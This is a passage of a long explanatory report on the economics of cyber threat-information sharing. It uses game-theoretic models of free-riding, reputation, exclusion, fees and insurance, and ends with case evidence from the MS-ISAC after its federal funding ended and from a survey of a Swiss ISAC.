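A firm that does not trust its partner enough for a full exchange can begin by sharing something less valuable. If the first exchange is a tenth of the normal size, the firm risks losing 0.4 instead of 4. At δ = 0.5, it then needs to be only 7 per cent confident that its partner will reciprocate, instead of 67 per cent.

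However, a partner that plans to free-ride may share the first small item in order to receive a bigger one. Suppose each exchange is worth k times the one before. If the partner withholds now, it gets nothing next period, because the other firm stops sharing. If it waits one more period before withholding, it gives up 4 now and gains 10k next period, in units of the current exchange. It will wait if its δ is above 0.4 / k. A tenfold jump therefore exposes only partners with a δ below 0.04, while doubling exposes those below 0.2 and growth of 25 per cent exposes those below 0.32. Slower growth exposes more of the partners that would not share at full value, but the firms spend longer exchanging information of little use.

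Firms can share threat information in stages, starting with malicious addresses, then attackers' methods, then their own breaches. Some firms never share more than the addresses. For *Share and benefit*, Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2026) interviewed 15 security professionals, mostly in Europe, about what would make their organisations share. Three used closed groups, mainly on email, Slack or Telegram, to exchange data they had collected themselves. They held back anything more sensitive because they received little in return and could not share anonymously.

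### The risk that a partner leaks the information

In the same interviews, 14 of the 15 participants gave distrust of recipients as an obstacle to sharing. They mainly feared that an incident would become public. If a report has a probability q of leaking and a leak costs the firm 100, L, the cost of sharing, rises from 4 to 4 + 100q. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger can sustain sharing only if L is at most 9, so the firm will stop sharing if q is above 5 per cent, even if it is certain its partner will share in return.

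The threat to stop sharing is also a weak deterrent to leaks. A firm that reads about its breach in the newspapers may not know which recipient leaked the information. If attackers abandon a server the firm reported, it cannot tell whether they saw the report or moved for another reason.

A firm that fears misuse also needs more confidence that its partner will share before it shares anything itself. Suppose firm 1 suspects that a partner who never shares would also misuse its report, causing it to lose a further 20. Firm 1 would then lose 24 instead of 4 by trying to share with such a partner. At δ = 0.9, the probability it must assign to its partner sharing, for the attempt to be worthwhile, rises from 7 to 32 per cent.

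Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues model this second kind of trust by dividing the cost of sharing by a trust score between 0 and 1. A report that costs 4 to send to a fully trusted partner costs 8 at a score of 0.5. At scores below 0.4, it costs more than the 10 that a firm gains from its partner's report. But in their simulations every pair has a fixed score of 0.5, so the results do not show what happens as firms come to trust each other.

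### Choosing who receives what

Firms can limit leaks by sending sensitive information to fewer people. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report, a report sent to five firms will leak about 5 per cent of the time and one sent to fifty about 39 per cent. Leaking a list of malicious addresses matters little, and sharing it widely is useful, so a firm should choose the audience separately for each item.

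Organisations usually use the *Traffic Light Protocol*, which marks information with a colour to show how far recipients may pass it on. Red information is for the individual recipients only, green is for the community, and clear is for anyone. *Blockchain-Based Model for Incentivized Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (Venčkauskas, Jusas and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of amber. Under plain amber, a recipient may share the information within its own organisation and with its clients, while "amber+strict" excludes the clients. A recipient who ignores the colour can still forward the file.

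Software can enforce some of the label's restrictions. *Practical Cyber Threat Intelligence in the UK Energy Sector* (Paice and McKeown, 2022) reports that companies in the sector had been slow to cooperate partly because they could not control which intelligence went to whom. Paice and McKeown set up a simulated MISP community on virtual machines, loaded ten public threat reports and checked where they went. They compared several arrangements, including a central hub and direct exchange between equals, and tested tags that restrict where a report can go, for example to UK organisations only. They concluded that companies can trust MISP if they understand its limitations and write their tags and sharing rules carefully. However, the test covered only the software, and MISP cannot stop someone at another company from repeating a report they have read.

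Many communities rely on members knowing each other. Paice and McKeown cite the European financial sector's information-sharing centre, which requires members to attend meetings and excludes any that miss three in a row. This requirement builds trust but also keeps the group small.

### Members who join in order to attack

An attacker could join a sharing community to find out what defenders know. Reittinger and colleagues point out that attackers on an open platform could see that defenders had detected their addresses and methods, and then change them. Such a member could avoid free-riding and earn excellent standing by sharing genuine information about rival criminals every month.

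*Game Theoretic approach applied in Cybersecurity Information Exchange Framework* (Thakkar, 2020) models an exchange that cannot tell its regular members from its malicious ones in advance. The exchange checks the information it receives for anomalies, and beliefs about each member change with the results. In the simulations, the exchange did best when it detected as many anomalies as possible while processing as little information as possible.

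An exchange should not expel a member over one anomaly, because the member may well be honest. For example, suppose 2 per cent of members are malicious, and a check flags 80 per cent of malicious members and 10 per cent of honest ones. After one flag, the chance that the member is malicious is only 14 per cent. It rises to 57 per cent after a second independent flag and 91 per cent after a third. Because the member still receives reports during this time, the exchange might restrict it to information marked green or clear under the Traffic Light Protocol after the first flag, and expel it after the third.

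### Standing among firms that seldom meet

Two firms that exchange information only once can't lose future sharing with each other, but they may still share if other firms find out what they did. Bank C might share with bank A because A earlier shared with bank B, which is called *indirect reciprocity*. Kantola, Kabir and Loiseau apply this idea to Internet hosts in *Cooperation and End-to-End in the Internet*. Any host can send traffic to a stranger and then disappear, so they propose a reputation system that collects evidence of misbehaviour across the whole network. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, reputation can produce cooperation and lower malicious players' payoffs.

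Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) examined how a community can enforce sharing among members who keep changing partners. In one version, members know only what has happened to them. A firm that meets a partner who withholds then withholds from everybody, and its later partners do the same, so withholding spreads through the community. The prospect of this collapse can deter a patient firm from starting it. But the number of firms that withhold can at most double each month, so in a community of 32 the collapse takes at least five months to reach everyone. A mistake can also start the collapse. If 20 firms each have a 5 per cent chance of failing to share by mistake, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does so in the first month.

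In Kandori's other version, each member carries a label that shows future partners whether it has recently broken the rules. Members then punish only the offender, and patient members can sustain sharing in a community of any size. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys later models of large populations and emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on what information people have and which rewards and punishments they can use.

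### What a record of standing must contain

A record that lists only whether each firm shared last month is not enough to make members punish a firm that withholds. Suppose members withhold from any firm that withheld in the previous month. A withholds from B in January, so C withholds from A in February. C's record now looks as bad as A's did, so D withholds from C in March, and so on through the community. C can foresee that punishing A would save it 4 but lose it a report worth 10 next month. At δ = 0.9 it therefore prefers to share, and A goes unpunished.

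The record therefore needs to include the standing of the firm on the other side:

| | Partner was in good standing | Partner was in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shared | Good standing | Good standing |
| The firm withheld | Bad standing | No change |

Under these rules, C saves 4 by punishing A and keeps its own good standing. A can regain good standing by sharing with its next partner, even though that partner withholds. Withholding without good reason saves a firm 4 but loses it 10 in the next period, so a firm prefers to share if δ is at least 0.4. This is the same threshold as for tit-for-tat, but members are now willing to carry out the punishment, and a firm that lapses by accident loses only one report.

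Under these rules, somebody must still judge whether a firm withheld. With the detection rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.1 used earlier, withholding raises the chance of bad standing by only 0.7, and the required δ rises to 0.57. Members must also be able to withhold reports from one firm at a time. They can do this on MISP, where a firm can send a report to a named group, but not in a forum that everybody reads.

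Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues propose a rule for scoring a firm's reputation with each partner. The score rises by 30 per cent when the firm's report protects the partner against a new attack, stays the same when the firm shares something that does not help, and falls by 30 per cent when the firm withholds. The rule sensibly avoids punishing a firm for sending a warning that the recipient did not need. But it ignores why a firm withholds, so a firm that withholds from a free-rider loses as much reputation as the free-rider does. The rule also requires knowing whether a firm that sent nothing useful had decided to share, which is easy in a simulation but very hard between two banks.

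### A platform that pays for reputation

Venčkauskas and colleagues, most of them at Kaunas University of Technology, propose a system in which the same points determine a member's reputation and its share of the money. It runs on a *blockchain*, a record that the members keep jointly so that no single one can alter it. The system works as follows:

1. Members pay a subscription. Those who pay more can read more sensitive information, with a separate channel for each Traffic Light Protocol colour. The clear channel is free.
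2. A member that uploads a report immediately receives 100 points, whatever the report's quality. A member that downloads it receives 10.
3. Readers can rate the report from 1 to 10 for accuracy, timeliness, completeness and consistency, and they receive 10 points for a review. A good rating adds to the contributor's points and a bad one reduces them.
4. The contributor accepts or rejects each review, and has to give reasons for a rejection. Accepted reviews appear beside the report. The first three valid reviewers receive extra points, and the contributor also receives points for each review it includes.
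5. At the end of the year, the system divides the subscription money in proportion to the points that members earned. Points from the last five years make up a member's reputation.

The researchers built a working prototype and simulated the payments with a subscription of €500. With ten members, a firm that contributed one report received 130 points worth €8.92 each, about €1,160. With 100 members, it received about €2,750. The payment grows because the number of reports stays at two while the subscription fund grows from €5,000 to €50,000. With 50 members, adding a third report cuts the value of a point from €18.38 to €12.25. The researchers conclude that the scheme motivates firms to share, but the simulation cannot show this because no firm in it decides whether to share. It assumes that every member is as active as possible, every report is good and every review is valid.

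A community that sells access to its most sensitive channel would have to check carefully who its members are, because an attacker would gladly pay a few hundred euros to read it.

### A platform that hides members' names

Reittinger and colleagues at the University of Regensburg built a platform based on what their interview participants asked for. Participants wanted to know that every member of the community was trustworthy, but did not want other members to know which firm had sent a particular report.

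Existing members vote on whether to admit an applicant. An outside payment company then checks the applicant's identity and registers a pseudonym for it. This company can see who the members are but not what they trade. To sell a report, a member publishes a description on a blockchain and keeps the report itself on its own server. The software suggests a price based on similar reports. A buyer pays with tokens, receives the report directly from the seller and rates it from one to five stars. A new report shows the seller's average rating until buyers have rated it. Members who do not rate enough of their purchases cannot buy or sell until they catch up. Participants thought it reasonable to require ratings for 50 to 70 per cent of purchases.

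Members who trade enough also earn a label they can show customers. The software uses a cryptographic proof to transfer the label from the pseudonym to the firm's real name without revealing that the pseudonym belongs to the firm.

The team had planned to observe a community using the platform for several months, but privacy constraints prevented this, so they held 14 sessions in which security professionals tried the prototype and discussed it. Participants said they would be more willing to share. This is weak evidence about what their firms would do, especially as 11 of the 14 had already taken part in the interviews that shaped the design.

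A firm that is much larger than the others, or trades much more, may be easy to identify despite its pseudonym, so Reittinger and colleagues recommend communities with enough members of similar size. Pseudonyms also prevent firms from using what they know about the people behind a report, which is where much of the trust in small groups comes from.

### How members can manipulate a score

Ratings on both platforms cover only the reports that members share. A bank that sells one excellent report and withholds twenty others can have five stars. The Kaunas points reward volume, but they also reward a firm for splitting one report into five. Members cannot use either score to distinguish a free-rider from a firm that had little to report.

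Points for uploading can also reward worthless reports. With the weights in the Kaunas simulation, the worst possible review gives a rating of −8, which the system multiplies by a penalty factor. If that factor is below 12.5, a contributor still gains points from a useless report that receives one such review. The contributor can also reject the review to try to keep it from appearing.

Two firms could buy each other's reports and give them five stars. Reittinger and colleagues suggest looking for pairs that rate each other unusually often, but they expect few firms to try this because each would have to reveal its pseudonym to the other. Several members could also agree to give a competitor bad ratings, which Paice and McKeown mention as a way to force a firm out of a community. This is easy when a report has few ratings. Five false one-star ratings lower an average of 4.5 to 2.3 if the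 report has three honest ratings, but only to 3.8 if it has 20. The Regensburg participants thought that two or three ratings would be enough for a first indication of quality, which is probably true only if the raters are honest.

A firm could also build a good average rating by selling cheap, accurate lists of addresses and then sell a worthless breach report at a high price. Showing the seller's average on every new report makes this easier. Separate averages for different kinds of information would help prevent it.

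Finally, a firm with bad standing might rejoin under a new name. If newcomers start in good standing, the firm can withhold, collect 10 and repeat this next month under another name. If newcomers start in bad standing, they have to share once before anybody shares with them. A firm with a bad record has to do the same under its old name, so it gains nothing by changing names. However, starting in bad standing gives every honest newcomer −4 in its first period instead of 6, which may put off the firms that a community most wants to attract. Checking identities, as the Regensburg platform does, avoids some of this loss.

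### Standing with members and reputation with customers

A breach report can improve a firm's standing with its peers but damage its reputation with customers and investors. If the reports become public, a firm that tells its peers about six breaches a year looks less secure than one that hides the same number. A customer who sees only the reports cannot tell whether the first firm suffers more attacks, detects more of them or is more honest.

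Firms can share reports without putting their names on them. On MISP, a firm can ask another organisation to publish a report on its behalf, but Reittinger and colleagues point out that this organisation still learns about the incident. The Regensburg pseudonyms hide the firm's name from other members as well, while the ratings still count towards its standing.

The customer label is meant to align the two reputations. Several participants liked the idea of showing customers and business partners that they took security seriously. Gal-Or and Ghose assume a similar effect, in which customers reward firms for sharing. But participants did not want the platform to publish how many reports a firm must sell to earn the label, because customers could then infer that the firm had suffered an incident. Reittinger and colleagues recommend keeping the sales requirement low, partly because firms have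 limited control over how much they sell. A low requirement also lets a firm display the label while withholding nearly everything it knows.

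## Free-riding in large groups, and exclusion, fees and rewards

An ISAC can have thousands of members, so a firm that withholds its own information may still receive reports from everybody else. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments*, extend the stage game to a group of N firms. C(x) is the payoff of a firm that shares when x firms share in all, including itself. D(x) is the payoff of a firm that withholds while x others share. The game is an *N-person prisoner's dilemma* if it meets two conditions:

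1. D(x − 1) > C(x) for every x from 1 to N. A firm does better by withholding, however many others share.
2. C(N) > D(0) = 0. Every firm is better off when all share than when none do.

In their simplest example, each of N firms gains G from every other firm that shares and loses a total of L if it shares itself. The game meets condition 1 when L is above zero, and condition 2 when (N − 1)G is above L. With ten firms, G = 10 and L = 4, each firm gets 86 if all share and 0 if none do, but a firm that withholds while the other nine share gets 90.

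Sharing can be worthwhile in a group even when it would not be for a pair. If G were 1, two firms that both shared would each end with −3, but six firms that all shared would each end with 1.

Larger groups also seem to need less patience. Under grim trigger with perfect monitoring, a firm that withholds still saves only 4, but it loses the later reports of all the others. The two-firm threshold of L / G becomes

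δ ≥ L / ((N − 1)G),

which is 0.04 for ten firms and less than 0.01 for fifty. If this were the whole story, free-riding would be a smaller problem in a large ISAC than between two banks.

### Why larger groups are harder after all

Firms in one sector often see the same attacks, so the tenth report about a phishing wave adds less than the first. Naghizadeh and Liu allow for this overlap in another example, where each additional firm that shares adds less to a firm's gain. If the first adds 10 and each later one adds 80 per cent as much as the one before (8, 6.4 and so on), the total gain stays below 50 however many firms share, and the required δ levels off at about 0.08.

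With this much overlap, full sharing is no longer best for the group, whose total payoff is highest when only 23 of the fifty firms share. The last of the fifty to share gives up 4 to add about 0.01 to the combined payoff of the other forty-nine. In practice a group could not excuse 27 firms from sharing, because nobody knows in advance which firms will see an attack first.

Members may also lose more by sharing in a larger group. Using the earlier figures of a 1 per cent leak risk per recipient and a loss of 100, L rises from 4 to about 43 for a breach report that goes to forty-nine others. The required δ is then 0.86 if information overlaps.

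False alarms reduce payoffs even more. Suppose a firm that shares has a 5 per cent chance each period of appearing to withhold, and all firms stop sharing for ever once any firm appears to withhold. If ten firms all share, the chance of no false alarm in a given period is 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), so sharing lasts about 2.5 periods on average. At δ = 0.9, each firm averages 19 per period instead of 86. The table assumes that the group always notices real withholding.

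| Firms | δ needed with a fixed gain and no false alarms | δ needed with overlap and no false alarms | δ needed with overlap and 5% false alarms | Average number of periods before false alarms end sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.08 | No δ is enough | 1.1 |

Overlap and false alarms raise the δ that firms need much more together than separately. With false alarms but no overlap, fifty firms would need a δ of only 0.11, because the reports at stake would be worth 490 to each firm instead of 50.

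### Excluding one firm instead of ending the exchange

When one of two firms withholds a report and sharing stops, the punishment also hurts the other firm. In a group of ten, it hurts nine others, each of which loses 86 per period because one firm withheld a report. The threat to end all sharing is also hard to believe, because the nine would have every reason to agree to keep sharing among themselves and get 76 each.

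Excluding the offender deters withholding as well as everybody stopping would, because either way a firm that withholds gets 90 in that period and 0 afterwards. Each remaining member loses only the 10 it gained from the offender's reports, and almost nothing if the group's information overlaps heavily. Taking one name off a distribution list also takes no effort.

Exclusion can also be temporary. Suppose ten firms exclude any firm that appears to be free-riding, then readmit it after one period. With 5 per cent false alarms, each firm's payoff averages about 78 per period, four times as much as under grim trigger, and the required δ is only 0.05. With fifty firms and overlapping information, one-period exclusion works if δ is at least 0.09, while grim trigger cannot work.

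Exclusion can deter withholding even when the evidence is poor. At δ = 0.9, a firm in this group of fifty will share if withholding raises its chance of being out of the group next period by about ten percentage points. But, as with two firms, the evidence has to show which firm withheld.

### What makes threat information excludable

Economists call a good *excludable* if its supplier can stop people who have not paid or contributed from using it. Threat information is only partly excludable. A group can send reports only to named members, but any member can forward them, and an excluded firm may buy similar information from a security company or hear it from a friend.

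Such alternatives quickly weaken the penalty. In the group of fifty, a member gains 50 from the others' reports and loses 4 by sharing its own, leaving 46. If an excluded firm could still obtain 80 per cent of the information elsewhere, it would get 40 without sharing anything, so exclusion would reduce its payoff by only 6. The δ required for one-period exclusion then rises from 0.09 to 0.73. A firm that could obtain 92 per cent elsewhere would lose nothing by being excluded.

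Delaying non-members' access to information is often easier to enforce than keeping it secret from them. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves American state and local governments. According to the *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*, the public can read cleaned-up versions of MS-ISAC analysts' reports about two weeks after members receive them. Advisories from its operations centre typically appear on its website within 72 hours of being emailed to members. Its free feed of indicators contains only those that come from open sources or that the operations centre no longer sees in active use against members.

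Delaying access protects a group best when its members share short-lived indicators. A 72-hour delay is as good as complete exclusion for a phishing wave that lasts less than a day, but a two-week delay is a mild penalty for a description of an attacker's methods, which may stay useful for months. However, short-lived indicators are also the easiest to share and need protection least.

Exclusion can also hurt the remaining members, because the excluded firm's breaches may spread to them. Closely connected firms may therefore prefer to fine a free-rider and keep it informed.

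### Fees and deposits

An ordinary membership fee pays for staff and servers but gives members no reason to share. If each of ten firms pays 3 per period, a firm gets 83 by sharing and 87 by withholding, so withholding is still better by 4.

A group can close this gap by collecting a deposit from every member and, if a monitor judges that a member has withheld information, dividing that member's deposit among the others. This works like the money transfer between two firms described earlier. With the same error rates, a deposit of 5.7 is also enough for fifty firms, because withholding still saves a firm only 4.

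### Subsidising the first members

An exchange can also vary its fee as it grows. Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues, in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Framework for Cyber-threat Information Sharing*, study this with an *evolutionary game*, in which firms gradually switch to whatever has been earning more. Each firm either joins the exchange and shares, or stays out. Its own security investment I is worth a log(1 + I) to it, and when two firms both share, this value is multiplied by S, which is above 1. The extra gain from mutual sharing is therefore

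b = (S − 1) × a log(1 + I).

A firm that joins also pays a sharing cost x and a fee c, which is a subsidy when negative. The payoffs below leave out the term a log(1 + I), which a firm gets in every case.

| | Firm 2 joins and shares | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins and shares | Each gets b − x − c | Firm 1 gets −x − c, firm 2 gets 0 |
| Firm 1 stays out | Firm 1 gets 0, firm 2 gets −x − c | Each gets 0 |

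If a proportion m of firms belong to the exchange, a member gains mb on average and pays x + c. Membership therefore changes at the rate

m(1 − m)(mb − x − c).

It stops changing when nobody belongs, when everybody does, or when m is exactly (x + c) / b. An outcome is *evolutionarily stable* if a few firms that try something else do worse and switch back. Staying out is stable if x + c is above 0, and full membership is stable if x + c is below b. When both are stable, (x + c) / b is a tipping point. Membership grows if it starts above this point and collapses if it starts below. With b = 10 and x = 4, the fee moves the tipping point as follows:

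| Fee c | Tipping point | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (a subsidy) | None | Membership grows to 100% from any start above zero |
| 0 | 40% | Membership grows if at least four firms in ten already belong |
| 3 | 70% | Membership grows only from above 70% |
| 6 or more | None below 100% | Firms leave until nobody belongs |

Tosh and colleagues conclude that an exchange should pay firms to join at first and start charging once membership has passed the tipping point. The subsidy can shrink as membership grows. In the example, it must exceed 3.5 when 5 per cent of firms belong and 2 when 20 per cent do, and the exchange can stop paying above 40 per cent. Charging later carries a risk, because a fee of 5 raises the tipping point to 90 per cent. If slightly more than a tenth of the firms then left for some unrelated reason, the rest would follow.

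Under this scheme, the exchange only needs to know how many firms belong, and each firm only needs to know the payoffs from its own past choices. In simulations by Tosh and colleagues, 100 firms learned this way, each becoming more likely to repeat a choice that had earned it more than its average payoff.

The scheme needs so little because its model leaves out free-riding. In the model, any firm that joins also shares, and a firm that stays out gains nothing from those inside. The game is a stag hunt, like the one in which two banks had to combine their halves of a case. The fee schedule works well for getting firms to join an empty exchange, but it doesn't solve the problem of members who join and then report nothing.

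*Cyber-Investment and Cyber-Information Exchange Decision Modeling*, by Tosh, Molloy and colleagues, lets a firm belong to the exchange and choose how much to share. The exchange adds a bonus that grows with the firm's own contribution and shrinks as the others share more. Suppose ten firms have ten items each. If the other nine share 30 items in all, a firm that shares its ten gets a bonus worth about as much as 27 further items. If the others share all 90, the bonus is worth about two. A firm that shares nothing gets no bonus but still receives what the others share.

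To calculate this bonus, the exchange needs to know how much information each firm could have shared, but a firm that withholds information can hide how much it has.

### Dividing the value of each report

Vakilinia and Sengupta use a *coalitional game*, in which firms can make binding agreements, to ask how firms should divide the proceeds of sharing. In their model, a firm that finds a software vulnerability submits it to a trusted server, which checks it and calculates how much each member would save by fixing its systems in time. That saving is the probability that attackers would exploit the flaw multiplied by the damage they would do. The members who benefit pay a fee, the finder receives the total, and each firm settles its balance at the end of the cycle.

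They analyse two standard rules for setting the payments. One is the *Shapley value*, which pays each player the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the players could join. Suppose firm A has found a flaw, and fixing it would save firm B 10 and firm C 20. A adds nothing if it joins first, 10 if it joins after B only, 20 after C only, and 30 if it joins last. Its average over the six possible orders is 15. B keeps 5 of its saving and pays A the other 5, while C keeps 10 and pays A 10. The other rule, the *nucleolus*, minimises the largest shortfall between what any subgroup receives and what it could get on its own. It gives the same division here.

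A firm whose cost of disclosure is 4 would share on these terms, even in a single exchange. The payment comes from what the others save, so it rises with the size of the group and the usefulness of the report. Nobody has to detect withholding, since a firm that keeps a flaw to itself receives no payment for it.

However, the server must be able to confirm that the flaw is real, which is feasible for software but much harder for an account of a breach. It also needs an accurate figure for what the information is worth to each member, because if B could pretend that the flaw would cost it 2 instead of 10, its fee would fall from 5 to 1.

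An attacker who learns that a firm paid a high fee for news of a flaw in one database product can infer that the firm keeps valuable data in it. Vakilinia and Sengupta therefore use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the rewards to limit what anyone can infer about a single firm's fee. The noise makes the payments slightly less fair, and the researchers spread this unfairness among the participants.

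### Tying membership to insurance

In *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, Liu, Zafar and Au (2014) use game theory to show that the membership policies of many sharing alliances can lead to free-riding or to no sharing at all. For FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, they propose a policy that includes an insurance option, and show that it can align members' incentives and lead to the best outcome for the group. If members also make transfer payments to one another, every firm is better off joining. They demonstrate this with a simulation that compares breach losses with and without the plan.

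Unlike most of the other schemes, insurance reveals breaches without the insurer having to search for them, because a firm must report a breach to be compensated for it. Reporting is the better choice for the firm when the payout is larger than its loss from disclosing the breach. But this covers only attacks that cause an insured loss. A bank that stopped a phishing wave has nothing to claim for, even though its information would be just as useful to the others. Claims may also arrive weeks after an attack, when the attacker's addresses and file hashes are no longer useful but information about its methods still is.

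### Selling alerts

If firms can sell threat information, a firm that contributes nothing has to pay for what it uses. *TRIDEnT* (Alexopoulos, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2019) describes a marketplace for alerts from intrusion-detection systems, the software that watches a network for signs of attack. A seller advertises a live stream of alerts, listing its price, the expected number of alerts, and tags for the type of detector, network and attack. The paper's sample advertisement offers ten alerts an hour at $1 each. A buyer makes an offer, which the seller can refuse, for instance because it does not trust the buyer. If the seller accepts, it sends the buyer alerts in return for payments.

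Buyers rate the streams they receive. They pay a deposit with each offer, which gives them a reason to submit the rating. A new participant must destroy a sum of digital currency to obtain its initial trust score, so a firm with a bad record must pay again to return under a new name. The team built a working prototype on Ethereum, a public blockchain that can run programs.

A market requires less monitoring than any scheme that punishes withholding, because buyers only have to judge whether the alerts they paid for were good, and nobody has to know what the seller kept back. Prices can also be low. If sharing costs a firm 4 and it has nine buyers who each gain 10, it can cover its cost by charging each buyer 0.45.

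Overlap is a bigger difficulty, because if five firms can all report the same malicious address, each can undercut the others and the price falls towards zero. Sellers would then earn money mainly from alerts that few others have. Buyers can also pass on the alerts they bought. And a town that cannot afford a stream of alerts goes without it, even though one more copy would cost the seller almost nothing.

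Alexopoulos and colleagues support the design with a model of two selfish defenders and an attacker who strikes at random. They prove that a certain pattern of attacks, which leads the defenders to exchange information, recurs infinitely often. This doesn't guarantee frequent exchanges, because an event that happens once in ten years also happens infinitely often if the game never ends.

### Free-riding while a group is young

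Most of these models compare stable outcomes but do not show how long a group takes to reach one. *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* describes a *system dynamics* model, which simulates how quantities such as trust or workload feed back on one another over time. The model includes decisions by managers and security staff in each organisation. Free-riding may make sharing more volatile and less beneficial early on. Later, cost savings and the perceived usefulness of the information are likely to make the programme succeed.

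In this account, managers respond to whether the shared information seems useful and saves money, which they can see for themselves without identifying free-riders. If real groups behave the same way, a sponsor that judges a new exchange after its first year may close one that would have recovered. We cannot tell from a simulation how long the early period lasts for any particular group.

### The Multi-State ISAC after federal funding

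The MS-ISAC followed roughly the path that Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues recommend, with a long period of subsidy and then a fee, although its operator, the Center for Internet Security, did not choose the timing. According to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), the MS-ISAC began to receive federal money in 2005 and offered its services free to members. The government cancelled funding for ten categories of its work on 6 March 2025, and the rest of the funding ended on 30 September. The operator paid for the cancelled work in the meantime, then introduced fees based on the size of each member's budget. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that the government had cited overlap with other federal programmes and a change in its priorities as its reasons.

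On the day the funding ended, the centre had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70 per cent, as Cybersecurity Dive reported from the operator's figures:

| Members in June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| States | 21 |
| Territories | 2 |
| Local bodies with their own membership | About 2,700 |
| Local bodies covered by a statewide membership | 2,895 |

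Many members left for financial reasons. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Some states had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees were introduced. Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and decided that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Thousands of localities had neither cancelled nor paid, and the centre had begun to remove them, starting with those that used few of its services.

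States recovered some of the loss by buying statewide memberships. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) counted eleven states that had committed to one by 3 February, and by June there were fifteen. Towns in these states can join free but are not enrolled automatically. Texas's membership, which ran to November 2026, was open to more than 6,000 public bodies. That is over twice as many as had joined through all fifteen states' memberships by June, so price is probably not the only obstacle. Some towns may not know they can join, or may have nobody with time to read the alerts.

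The loss of members had a surprisingly small effect on the data. The centre still collected information from about 400,000 computers and other devices, thousands of users of its domain-blocking service and nearly 1,100 network sensors, all only slightly fewer than before. In its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center for Internet Security judges the effect on its threat intelligence to be minimal overall and in some respects positive. It has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to sell memberships, but the counts of devices and sensors also suggest that the effect was small.

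The most likely explanation is that most of the members who left had received information but supplied little. They were not necessarily free-riding, because a small town with no sensors or security staff has little to share. Most of the remaining data also comes from equipment that reports automatically, so the figures are weak evidence of whether members volunteer what they know about their own breaches.

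The fee therefore excluded bodies based on what they could pay rather than what they contributed. The remaining members lost little information, but thousands of local governments were left without prompt warnings. Sending those warnings to one more town costs almost nothing, which is the usual economic argument for funding such a service through taxes. The argument is weaker for help after an attack, because each additional member takes up staff time.

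So far the centre has not collapsed as the evolutionary model predicts for a group below its tipping point. All firms in the model are identical, but a large state gains far more from membership than a small library system, so some members can stay when others leave. Fixed costs could still drive more members out. The Center for Internet Security spent about $1 million a month subsidising the MS-ISAC in 2025. Split equally, that rate of $12 million a year would be about $650 for each original member but $2,100 for each member left in June. The smallest bodies actually pay less, and 254 of the 1,592 members with budgets below $25 million received a discount or free membership.

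Public money may return by other routes. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner to resume federal support. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) explains that FEMA, which distributes federal cybersecurity grants, at first barred recipients from spending them on MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 it allowed them to buy individual services through a membership organisation, but not to pay a membership fee that bundles services, because it cannot tell whether the price of a bundle is reasonable. A town could therefore buy a network sensor with a grant, but would need other money to join the group that shares the sensor's findings.

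## Do members contribute? Surveys and platform records

In the repeated-game models, a firm shares because its partners would stop sharing with it if it withheld. To find out whether real firms behave this way, researchers would need a dated record of who sent what to whom, including some periods in which a firm withheld. If its partners then sent less to that firm but as much as before to everyone else, and returned to their earlier level once it shared again, they would be following something like tit-for-tat. If they never returned to that level, they would be closer to grim trigger.

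Even a complete record of reports could mislead, because attacks come in waves. Suppose half of all months are busy and half are quiet, and each month has an 80 per cent chance of being the same kind as the one before. Two banks share everything they find, so each reports in 90 per cent of busy months and 20 per cent of quiet ones. Each bank then reports 68 per cent of the time if its partner reported the month before, but only 39 per cent of the time if its partner did not. This looks like tit-for-tat, although neither bank is responding to the other.

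An accident, such as a software failure that stopped one bank's reports for a month, would provide better evidence. If the bank's partners then sent it less, a wave of attacks could not explain the change. Researchers would also need to know what each firm had to report. Where the threat of retaliation works well, firms rarely withhold on purpose, so there may be hardly any retaliation to observe. Fudenberg and colleagues avoided these problems in the laboratory by recording every choice and reversing some at random. None of the field studies below has such data.

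### What members of a Swiss ISAC said

Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, surveyed the closed user group of MELANI, the Swiss national ISAC, in late 2017. Its 424 members are senior managers responsible for cybersecurity at public bodies and companies that run critical infrastructure. The government checks their backgrounds before admitting them, and sharing is voluntary. A member who posts a threat on the message board may receive comments, and interested members then meet in person to exchange details.

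The survey received 262 responses. *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, an earlier working paper by the same team, reports 189 complete questionnaires. The statistical models in the journal version use 188, which is 44 per cent of the membership. Members who never share may have been less likely to answer.

The researchers measured sharing in two ways. *Frequency* is a member's average agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I frequently share my information security knowledge with MELANI". *Intensity* is how often the member comments on what others have shared, in seven steps from "never" to "every time". Members thought highly of sharing in general, averaging 4.1 out of 5, but reported not doing much of it. Average frequency was 2.7, slightly below the neutral midpoint. Average intensity was 2.3, where 2 means commenting on less than 10 per cent of occasions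 and 3 means about 30 per cent.

The table shows which of the members' answers went with more or less sharing in the journal version's full models.

| What the member believes or expects | Frequency | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Others will help in return (social reciprocity) | Higher | Higher |
| Sharing will bring more pay or job security | Higher | No clear link |
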